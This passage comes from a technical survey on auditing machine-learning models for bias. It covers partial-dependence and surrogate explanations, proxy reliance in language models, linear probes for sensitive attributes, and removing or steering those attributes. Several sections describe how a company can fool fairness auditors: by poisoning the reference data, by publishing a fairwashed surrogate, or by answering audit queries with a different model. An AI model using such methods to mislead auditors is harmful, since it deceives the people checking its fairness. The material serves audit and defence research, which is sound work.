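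Plotting the ICE curve for every case can expose the attack, because the invented scores stand out. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves reveals much less. Accumulated local effects should be harder to manipulate this way, because calculating them changes each applicant's age only slightly.

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, changed the reference data and kept the model fixed. Their genetic algorithm makes many copies of the dataset, adds noise, swaps columns between copies, and keeps the copies whose partial dependence curves are closest to a chosen target. It never changes the column of the input being plotted. For neural networks, they also used a faster gradient-based method.

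They tried this on simulated data and on a public heart disease dataset, where they targeted the curve for age. With neural networks, they could turn a rising curve into a falling one, or the reverse. They also measured how far they could push a curve from its original shape, using a scaled squared distance. On the heart data, the average was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 77 for gradient boosting and 501 for a neural network. The manipulation barely affects linear models because, in an additive model, changing the other inputs moves the whole curve up or down without altering its shape.

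Someone who supplies the reference data can make a model look fairer without falsifying any records. In the hiring example, an employer with 750 nursing and 250 engineering applications could make the average effect of gender disappear by withholding 500 of the nursing applications. The auditor should therefore draw the sample, or at least check its composition against an independent source.

A company could also answer an auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses for its customers. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) proposes comparing the answers from the company's query interface with data collected independently. The comparison exposes manipulation only if the auditor has a good idea of how closely the two sources should agree.

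### Choosing a flattering surrogate

Many surrogates can fit a model almost equally well, so a company can choose to publish one that looks fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term "fairwashing" for any attempt to create a false impression that a model respects ethical values.

When two groups are the same size, a surrogate with fidelity F can hide a gap in their approval rates of up to 2(1 − F). For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no loan decisions, half of them about women. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the model in 100 cases. If it approves 50 women whom the model rejected and rejects 50 men whom the model approved, the approval rate rises by 10 points for women and falls by 10 for men, so the surrogate could hide a gap of 20 points.

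Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such surrogates among rule lists, which are short sequences of "if … then" rules. It minimises

$$(1 - \beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of cases where the rule list and the model differ, unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, and K is the number of rules. Raising β puts more weight on looking fair. For each dataset, they generated 50 rule lists under each of 12 settings. Among the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they picked the one with the highest fidelity.

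| Dataset | Groups compared | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1994 US census | Women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, Florida | Black and White people | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The models were random forests. When inputs were ranked by importance, gender fell from second in the income model to last in its surrogate, and race fell from fifth in the reoffending model to thirteenth in its surrogate. An auditor might well question the reoffending surrogate, which disagrees with its model in a quarter of cases, but the income surrogate looks acceptable.

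*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, reported higher fidelity with logistic regressions as surrogates. The surrogates were less than half as unfair as the models, and their fidelity was above 92% for predicting income, 96% for responses to a bank's marketing, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for reoffending. Surrogates fitted without a fairness constraint had only slightly higher fidelity, so even 81% would not have looked suspicious.

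Checking fidelity on new people doesn't reliably expose the trick either, because the surrogates matched the model about as well on people who weren't used to build them. They also often stayed accurate when the company changed its model. One surrogate matched 95% of a neural network's decisions and 93% to 95% of the decisions of three other models.

The 2021 study suggests reporting the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If that range is 0.02 to 0.17, for example, the unfairness of any one surrogate is little evidence of how unfair the model is. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing a surrogate's fidelity across subpopulations, and found that it differed much more for fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones. The direction of the errors also matters. In the loan example, the surrogate has 90% fidelity for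 both women and men, but its errors favour women and disadvantage men.

If auditors can query the model, they should calculate the gap from the model's own decisions and use a surrogate only to explain it. Fairwashing is most dangerous when a company publishes the surrogate and keeps the model secret.

### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An honest surrogate can also misstate a gap between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved exactly when this happens. Let r be the surrogate's output minus the model's output for one person, and let r̄ be the average of r within a group. Then

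$$\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} - \text{gap}_{\text{model}} = \bar{r}_1 - \bar{r}_0$$

The surrogate therefore gives the correct gap between the two groups only if its average error is the same for both. High overall fidelity doesn't guarantee this, because it mostly reflects the larger group. If fidelity is 97% for 90% of the applicants and 80% for the rest, overall fidelity is still 95.3%.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation for neural networks and logistic regressions, using data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending. The largest differences were for a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Its two global surrogates were a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and a small decision tree. Fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 13.5 points below average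 with the additive model, 11.5 points below with the tree and 21.4 points below with the local method LIME.

The average errors differed less, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Between pairs of racial groups, they differed by 3.9 points on average for the additive model and 4.9 for the tree. By the theorem, the surrogates overstated or understated the racial gaps by these same average amounts. For the neural network trained on the income data, the average errors for women and men differed by 0.3 points with the additive model and 0.5 with the tree.

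The smallest group did not always get the worst explanations. Giving each group equal weight when training the trees did not reliably help, and for one model of intensive-care patients it made the difference in fidelity between groups much larger. When the model was a neural network, retraining LIME on the cases it had got wrong reduced the differences on three of the four datasets but did not remove them. The safest course is to publish fidelity and average error separately for each group.

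For language models, the evidence concerns explanations of individual texts. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to GPT-2 and four models from the BERT family, the largest with about 355 million parameters. They scored the explanations on seven measures. One is how far the model's probability falls when the words that an explanation ranks as important are removed.

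In 72.4% of 5,040 runs, explanation quality differed significantly between texts about women and texts about men, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Which group had the better explanations varied between runs. The difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations in 54.8% of runs. A difference of 0.2 is small. If scores are normally distributed, a random explanation from the group with better explanations would score higher than one from the other group only 56% of the time.

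These percentages probably overstate the problem for a task like lending. In many of the runs, the model's task was to identify the gender in a sentence, so the texts about women and men also had different correct answers. Significant differences were less common when the models predicted reoffending from short descriptions. But the differences persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences, so biased training data can't be the whole explanation.

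### Proxies when the attribute is never shown

If a file doesn't mention race, a surrogate fitted to its fields has no coefficient for race. It may look neutral even though the model treats racial groups differently. For a linear surrogate, the difference between the groups' average scores is

$$\sum_j b_j\left(\bar{x}_{j,1} - \bar{x}_{j,0}\right)$$

where the last two terms are the groups' averages for input j. Suppose each extra level of neighbourhood deprivation adds 0.04 to an applicant's score for "bad", and Black applicants live in areas that are 1.5 levels more deprived on average. Deprivation then raises their average score by 0.06. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on how well deprivation predicts default, which neither the surrogate nor a partial dependence plot can show.

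Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured how much weight the evidence supports giving a field. They simulated patients described by numerical fields and asked language models which of two patients should have priority. In the main test, each patient had eight clinical fields that predicted risk and four proxies that tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The prompt never mentioned the groups, but it gave the fields and risk scores of 80 other patients, from which the model could work out which fields mattered.

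Wu and Xiao measured a model's reliance on the proxies by replacing one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group. Reliance is the average change in the probability that the model chooses that patient. This measure resembles the indirect effect in a causal dependence plot. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same 80 examples and measured its reliance the same way. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 99 pairs of patients, showing each pair in both orders.

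All four models relied on the proxies, by 21 to 29 percentage points, even when the proxies had no effect on risk. The regression's reliance was zero on average. In a version that gave the proxies neighbourhood and occupation names, Sonnet's reliance was 15.7 points even after the 80 examples were adjusted so that each proxy had exactly zero correlation with risk.

The models also adjusted far too little when the proxies did predict risk. As Wu and Xiao made the proxies more informative, the regression's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points. Pooled across the four models, reliance rose by only about 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the regression's reliance, though a repeated test of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless and 21 points when the regression's was 23. These two results would look much the same in an audit that reported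 only the size of the effect, although the first is unjustified and the second is about right.

The regression has an advantage because it assumes the linear form and noise level that Wu and Xiao used to generate the risk scores. But a learner with less prior information should still change its reliance as the evidence changes, and these models barely did.

The model's reliance on the proxies seems to come partly from treating higher values as greater need. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels carried the same information, and the proxies again had no effect on risk.

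| Model | Reliance, original numbers | Reliance, ordered levels | Reliance, arbitrary codes | Levels minus codes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Reliance was higher with ordered levels than with codes in every model, though for DeepSeek the interval includes zero. In three models, reliance was much lower with ordered levels than with the original numbers. Replacing numbers with levels changes both the precision of the data and how it looks, so this comparison can't show which change caused the drop.

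Accuracy was a poor guide to reliance. Two sets of examples gave Sonnet similar error rates in ranking patients, 27.3% and 25.8%, but its reliance was +10.1 points with one and −8.1 with the other. A lender that checks only how well a model ranks borrowers could miss a large dependence on proxies.

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on hospital records of patients with diabetes, where the proxies were type of insurance and source of admission, neither of which has a natural order. Switching them to values typical of the other racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. But Sonnet could respond strongly to insurance. When Wu and Xiao made Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) a predictor of risk, switching from private insurance to Medicaid moved Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points, while the true rule supported a change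 of only 10.4.

Wu and Xiao recommend reporting reliance next to an explicit reference, and replacing ordered labels with arbitrary ones to see whether reliance falls. They would start with deprivation scores, income bands and credit tiers, which have an obvious order and often differ between groups. The audit also has to use the real fields, because in a separate test on Sonnet, leaving out all the proxies understated the effect by about 14 points, and renaming them understated it by about eight.

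### Using explanations to find bias

Explanations based on inputs can also expose bias. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate-speech detection, where a model may wrongly label a comment toxic because it mentions a particular group. They used BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to compare 16 variants of methods that score each word's contribution to a prediction.

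For each comment, the researchers recorded the score that each explanation method gave to the word naming a race, gender or religion. They then replaced the word with one naming another group and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. This input substitution test provided an independent check on the explanations. The best methods gave identity words higher scores in comments where the substitution had a larger effect. One of these methods, occlusion, removes a word and records the change in the output. Others use the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's representation.

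The gradient method separated biased from unbiased predictions well in a test on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments that mentioned race. In the half with the highest scores, changing the group moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 in the other half. Asking a language model to identify the biased predictions worked much less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, and their average change was 0.065 points, compared with 2.59 for those it did not flag. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better. The average change was 4.42 points for the 399 predictions it flagged and 2.35 for the rest.

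The same scores were unreliable for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked several versions of each model, some trained or prompted to be less biased, by the average score of identity words. They then compared the rankings with the results of substitution tests on new comments. No explanation method consistently ranked the versions as well as a substitution test on a separate validation set, and that test often took less computation. It ranked the Llama and Qwen versions perfectly.

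Wang and colleagues suggest that attempts to reduce bias also change how a model's explanations behave, so scores from different versions of a model may not be comparable. Penalising high scores for identity words during training reduced several kinds of bias, with little loss of accuracy. But explanations based on attention then became much worse at detecting the remaining bias, especially if the training had penalised attention. Occlusion and most methods based on gradient size still worked. A low score for "Black" or "woman" is therefore weak evidence of fairness if the developer trained the model to produce low scores on the same measure.

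## What does a probe's accuracy show about a sensitive attribute?

A lender that deletes gender from its loan files can train a probe to test whether the model still infers each applicant's gender from the remaining information. Most researchers use a linear probe, a logistic regression with the model's activations as inputs.

### Training a probe

The lender first needs files from applicants whose gender it knows, say 1,000 women (labelled 1) and 1,000 men (labelled 0). It runs the language model on every file and saves the activation vector h from one layer and one token. It then fits

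$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where p is the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. If h had just two entries, 2.0 and −1.0, and the fitted values were w = (0.8, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the sum would be 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p would be 0.82. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each file lies along it.

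Training chooses the w and b that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where y is the label. The first term penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, a probe with 4,000 weights could almost always fit 2,000 labels perfectly, even random ones. The lender therefore has to test the probe on files that played no part in its training.

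The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen woman's file above a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The lender also has to choose a layer, and the best one varies. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got the best results from middle layers. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) scanned every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. The last layer was never the best, and the best one was often near the start when only some of the texts mentioned the attribute. They suggest that the evidence lay in particular words, which early layers represent most directly.

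Picking the layer with the highest test score makes a probe look better than it is. If 48 layers were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.045 too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this inflation by choosing the layer using only the training data and using the test data only once.

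A simple probe also needs a single vector per text, so the lender can use the last token's vector or the average over all the tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes an attention probe, which instead learns how much weight to give each token. The choice affects what a result means, because an average would include the vector for the word "netball" in the middle of a file even if no information about it reached the last token, where the model computes its verdict.

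The label determines what a probe learns to detect. Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict which of two words a model would call more positive, using the model's own answers as labels where possible. They then applied the probes to pairs that the models refused to compare. A probe for a Mistral model scored European countries higher than African ones. This probe detects an association with positive words, not an applicant's nationality, and its use here assumes that the direction it learned means the same thing for countries as for emotions.

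### From stated attributes to names and jobs

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested whether activations encode the gender, race and class of the person using a chatbot. They studied four models with downloadable weights: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B.

They wrote 2,500 prompts in which users stated whether they were male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe had to distinguish the user's attributes from other people's. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten languages. They trained a logistic probe on the last token's activations for every attribute and layer. The best layers were layer 20 of 40 in Magistral, 33 of 40 in Qwen, 13 in GPT-OSS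 and 13 of 16 in OLMo.

The probes' AUC was at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.921 for OLMo. These scores are unsurprising, since a classifier that searched for "I'm poor" would also do well. The probes still worked when users implied their gender, for example by mentioning being a father or mother, and when the conversation continued for several turns.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested the same probes on prompts that stated none of the three attributes. They took common first names for men and women and common surnames for Black and White people from US census records, and wrote 25 introductions for each name. Magistral's probes matched the census gender with an AUC of 0.989 and the census race with an AUC of 0.984. A word-counting classifier trained on explicit statements would have no basis for telling these names apart, so the association must come from the language model.

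They also tested 50 occupations. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the probes' ranking of the occupations and the ranking from US workforce figures. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Model | AUC, stated attributes | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
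| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |

A similar pattern appeared for 59 items such as sports, foods and vehicles, which 398 Americans had rated in an earlier survey. GPT-OSS's probes ordered 80.3% of item pairs the same way as the survey for gender and race, and 68.3% for class. Random ordering would give 50%.

Probe readings are harder to interpret when the user hasn't stated the attribute, because a probe returns a number for any text. A "male" reading for a user who is a plumber could mean that the activations encode a guess about this user's gender, or only that they encode the association between plumbers and men. Including other people in the probe's training prompts doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the plumber is the user in both cases.

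The associations probably come from the training data. OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could take a sample and have GPT-5 label the gender of people mentioned with each job or sport. The share of women for each one correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports.

#### Career recommendations

To look for effects on advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put a note in the system prompt that the user practised a certain sport. They chose the sports by the gender that the probes predicted from them. They then asked which job would suit the user in each of 200 pairs, with one stereotypically male job and one stereotypically female job per pair. They report that GPT-5 recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases after a male-associated sport and 62.5% after a female-associated one, a difference of 20 percentage points. But their caption describes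 these figures as shares of "stereotypical" recommendations. If "stereotypical" means that the job matches the sport's gender, GPT-5 chose the male job in only 37.5% of cases after a female-associated sport, and the difference is 45 percentage points.

GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests in which users stated their gender. GPT-OSS answered them, and its corresponding figures were 68.1% and 61.8%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti treat the effects of sports and stated gender as equivalent, but they are comparing two different models.

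The experiment shows that mentioning a sport can change GPT-5's career advice, but it is weaker evidence that encoded gender causes the change. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's activations, and people who box may differ from people who dance in ways other than gender that matter for a career. The researchers altered activations directly in the open models, but only for other questions, such as where a user's parents came from.

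In a separate test, GPT-OSS recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names as to those with male-sounding names. The test used only five names per gender, so one or two unusual names could have strongly affected the result.

### Memorising the answers

A probe may score well because the probe itself has learned the task. If a dataset contains 50 names and each appears in both the training and test texts, the probe only has to learn the label for each name. It could do this even if the model did not associate names with gender.

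*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a measure called *selectivity*, which is a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The paper studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them.

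| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe but much better at memorising, which is a reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy, but this may be because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

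For a probe that reads gender from names, the control task would give each name a random gender. If the probe scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, memorisation could explain most of its success. Testing on names that aren't in the training data, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do, removes this problem because the probe can't have memorised their labels.

Hai and Li trained probes to tell stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in sentences that didn't mention gender. The AUC was 1.000 in all six of their models, but the probes may have learned to recognize individual occupations, since there were only 16 and the same one could apparently occur in both training and test sentences with different wording. This is less of a concern for a second result, in which probes trained only on explicit markers such as "man" and "woman" ranked the same sentences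 by stereotype with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87.

A control can also target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a step's position in a model's written reasoning by shuffling labels among steps at the same position. Similarly, a lender could shuffle the gender labels among applicants with the same job. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn which jobs employ more women, but nothing else about gender. The difference between its score and that of a probe trained on the true labels would show how much the latter uses information other than the job.

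Barez and colleagues still recommend selectivity, but its interpretation is disputed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was itself a prompted language model. The probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, so it appeared to be the least selective probe tested, although other tests had suggested the opposite. A proposed explanation is that activations already encode which word is present, so a high control score does not come from the probe alone.

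### Words that accompany the attribute

Even a probe that memorises nothing may only be detecting words that a much simpler program could find. One can check this by training a classifier on the text alone, for example on counts of words and short sequences of letters, and comparing its score with the probe's.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied this check to well-known probes from Chen and colleagues (2024), which predict a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were trained on conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given attribute.

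| Attribute | Accuracy from text alone (95% interval) | Accuracy of the published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 |

The text classifier, which used no language model, was about as accurate as the probes. Garg concludes that the accuracies don't show whether the model represents the user internally, because the role-played conversations made the attributes obvious. A fair test needs texts with less obvious cues.

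Garg also proposes reporting how much of the possible improvement over the text classifier a probe achieves:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{text classifier}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{text classifier}}$$

The ceiling is the best score the full text allows, which Garg sets to 1 here. For gender, U is (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92) = 0.25. But if the text classifier's true accuracy is somewhere between 0.89 and 0.94, U could be anything from 0.45 down to zero. The measure is more useful when text alone predicts poorly. In another case Garg examined, a probe for whether statements are true scored 0.97 on a new type of statement, while a text classifier scored 0.49.

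Researchers can make the text baseline harder to beat. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies a different property, compares its probes with classifiers that use letter sequences, word sequences, and 14 features such as sentence length and punctuation. It also trains a probe on the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Beating this last baseline suggests that the layers contribute to the probe's accuracy. Researchers can also write test texts whose obvious words suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for the capabilities that a question requires, and probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79% right, compared with 62% for the text classifiers.

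#### Incidental and relevant mentions

*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, studies a question closely related to lending and includes a text baseline. The question is whether a prompt mentions an applicant's background only as an administrative detail or subtly implies that it should affect the decision. Language models wrote the study's 903 prompts, which cover 15 high-stakes domains and are each labelled with one of these two framings. The probes had to identify the framing in prompts from a different generator than the one used for their training prompts.

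The probes had an AUC of 0.93, so they misranked 7% of pairs containing one positive and one negative example. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts and ignores word order, had an AUC of 0.82 and misranked 18%. Classifiers that used ready-made sentence embeddings had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72. The result held for Llama and Qwen models, although the best layers differed.

This is better evidence than a high score alone, because the probes beat the bag-of-words classifier and also worked on prompts from another source. But the bag-of-words classifier also did well, so the vocabulary alone revealed much of the framing. A stronger text classifier might narrow the gap. The probes detect whether the text treats information such as race or gender as relevant, not what anyone's race or gender is. The study didn't test whether that changes the model's decisions.

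### Texts from another source

A probe that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025) trained linear probes on datasets that included short biographies, online comments and stereotypical sentences. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a group's texts that the probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

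| Test data | F1, probe trained on the same dataset | F1, probe trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (gender) | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Online comments (several attributes) | 0.38 | 0.23 |

With two groups of similar size, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5, so the transferred gender probes were practically useless as classifiers. They may still have learned something about gender, because F1 depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction. Most of the online comments mention no group, so a probe trained on them may rarely give a positive prediction for a biography, even if it ranks the biographies well. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it would show whether the ranking was also poor.

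A label can also mean different things in different datasets. Probes trained to detect mentions of race scored only 0.08 on tweets labelled by dialect, which is unsurprising because a tweet in African American English needn't mention race. In general, the probes detected gender and religion better than race and disability.

A classifier's accuracy can drop on a new source for more than one reason. Garg's text classifier, trained on GPT-3.5 conversations, predicted gender with an accuracy of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 conversations but 0.76 on Llama-2-Chat conversations. Garg attributes part of such drops to the style of the model that wrote the text. But a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat conversations reached only 0.77, so most of this drop seems to come from weaker gender cues in those conversations. When a probe is transferred, training another on the new source would show what score is possible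 there.

### One direction or several

For an attribute with two values, a linear probe always produces one direction, w. Its success doesn't show that the activations encode the attribute only along that direction. To check, a researcher can remove the part of each activation that lies along w,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and train a new probe on h′. If the new probe beats chance, other directions also carry information about the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues turned this into a method in 2020 by repeating the step until new probes fail.

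Attributes with more than two values usually need several directions. One approach that Schröder and colleagues used in 2025 averages the activations for each group, giving e₁ to e_k, and subtracts the overall average:

$$a_i = e_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

The vectors a₁ to a_k sum to zero, so three groups can differ along at most two directions, and six groups along at most five. A single direction would place racial groups in an order, much as accumulated local effects do, and there is no reason to expect the groups to be ordered this way in the activations.

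*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) examined whether sensitive attributes are linearly encoded by comparing linear probes with small neural networks. It used eight datasets and models including BERT, Llama, Pythia and OpenAI's embedding models. The linear probes did very slightly better overall, but the neural networks did better on dialect and on Jigsaw, the largest of the hate-speech datasets. When trained on Jigsaw, the neural networks also did better on other datasets, so they had not merely memorised its labels.

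Schröder and colleagues recommend starting with linear probes, but in some cases the two kinds of probe did about equally badly. The researchers scored probes by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect probe and equals the group's share of the texts for a random one. Linear probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for gender in biographies, but only 0.11 to 0.23 for the groups targeted in another hate-speech dataset. The researchers note that one direction is generally accepted as enough for binary gender, but that it is unclear whether one is enough for other attributes. Their comparison doesn't settle this, because a linear probe for several groups can use several directions.

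### What a weak result shows

Hai and Li show that a weak result can easily be mistaken for evidence that a model is unbiased. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences contained a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

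The drop follows from how AUC works. Suppose a probe separates the marked sentences perfectly and gives all the others middling scores. It then ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one of the two sentences is marked, and otherwise has to guess. If a share α of the sentences is marked, the highest possible AUC is

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{(1 - \alpha)^2}{2}$$

For α = 0.3, this is 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. The observed scores were slightly lower because each probe had a small training sample.

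A small audit can therefore miss an attribute that the model encodes clearly. If 5% of the texts contain a marker, even a perfect probe would average an AUC of only 0.549. With 100 test texts, half from each group, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of 0.058, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would require an AUC of about 0.595. The lender would need around 870 test texts for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A more flexible probe doesn't solve this problem. On Hai and Li's data, small neural networks scored lower than linear probes by a median of 0.015.

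A weak result can also come from the choice of layer or from a non-linear encoding. In the 2026 comparison by Schröder and colleagues, probes on OpenAI's embedding models detected dialect no better than guessing. These probes used the final layer, where the researchers suggest information about dialect may no longer be present, but an earlier layer might still encode it. A failed linear probe therefore shows that the probe could not find the attribute at that layer with those texts and labels. It is good evidence that the attribute isn't linearly encoded there only if the same setup can detect a similarly subtle attribute known to be present.

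Two perfect AUCs can't show which model encodes an attribute more strongly. Probes for gender in Qwen and age in GPT-2 XL both had an AUC of 1.000, but the gap between groups was about 8 times the spread within each group in Qwen and 40 times in GPT-2 XL.

### What an accurate probe establishes

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about an applicant's gender than the text does, but its layers can change the form of that information. In a file without a gender entry, the clues may be scattered across a job title, a hobby and a turn of phrase. If a linear probe predicts gender from the activations for such files better than a strong text classifier does from the text, and still works on files from another source, the model has combined some of those clues so that a single weighted sum of its activations can predict gender.

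An accurate probe shows that the attribute can be extracted from the activations. Like the probe, the attention and MLP parts of later layers start by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they could extract the attribute in the same way, but the probe can't show whether they do.

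## How can one test whether the model uses what a probe finds?

A researcher can test whether an encoded attribute affects the output score by removing the attribute from the activations, pushing the activations towards one value of it, or inserting activations from a text with a different cue for that attribute.

### Removing a direction

Removing the part of each activation that lies along a probe's weight vector makes the probe give the same answer for every applicant. If this also brings the model's scores for women and men closer together, the model was probably using something along that direction.

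Ravfogel and colleagues developed iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the removal for any other directions that carry gender. Soon afterwards, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which applies such a removal inside a language model and measures how much the model's predictions change.

Each round of removal also deletes a dimension that may have held other information. LEACE, a 2023 method by Nora Belrose and colleagues, needs only one step. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their average activations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The new activation is

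$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The two groups then have the same average activation, so no linear probe can do better than chance. A non-linear probe or the model's later layers might still distinguish the groups.

A gentler version moves every activation to a neutral value instead of to zero. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used

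$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u$$

where u is the direction, scaled to length one, and b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. Suppose women's files average 9 along u and men's average 7. Plain removal sets everyone to 0, which may be unlike anything the model normally computes, while this version sets everyone to 8. The difference matters in practice, because plain removal left some Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

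### Steering and swapping

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If v points from "male" towards "female", a positive α should make the model treat the applicant more like a woman, and a negative α more like a man. Applicants' activations start at different points along v, so adding the same multiple of v could take a neutral file to a typical female value and a clearly female file beyond any real one. Cyberey and colleagues therefore remove the part of each activation that lies along v, measured from the average for neutral texts, before adding the multiple.

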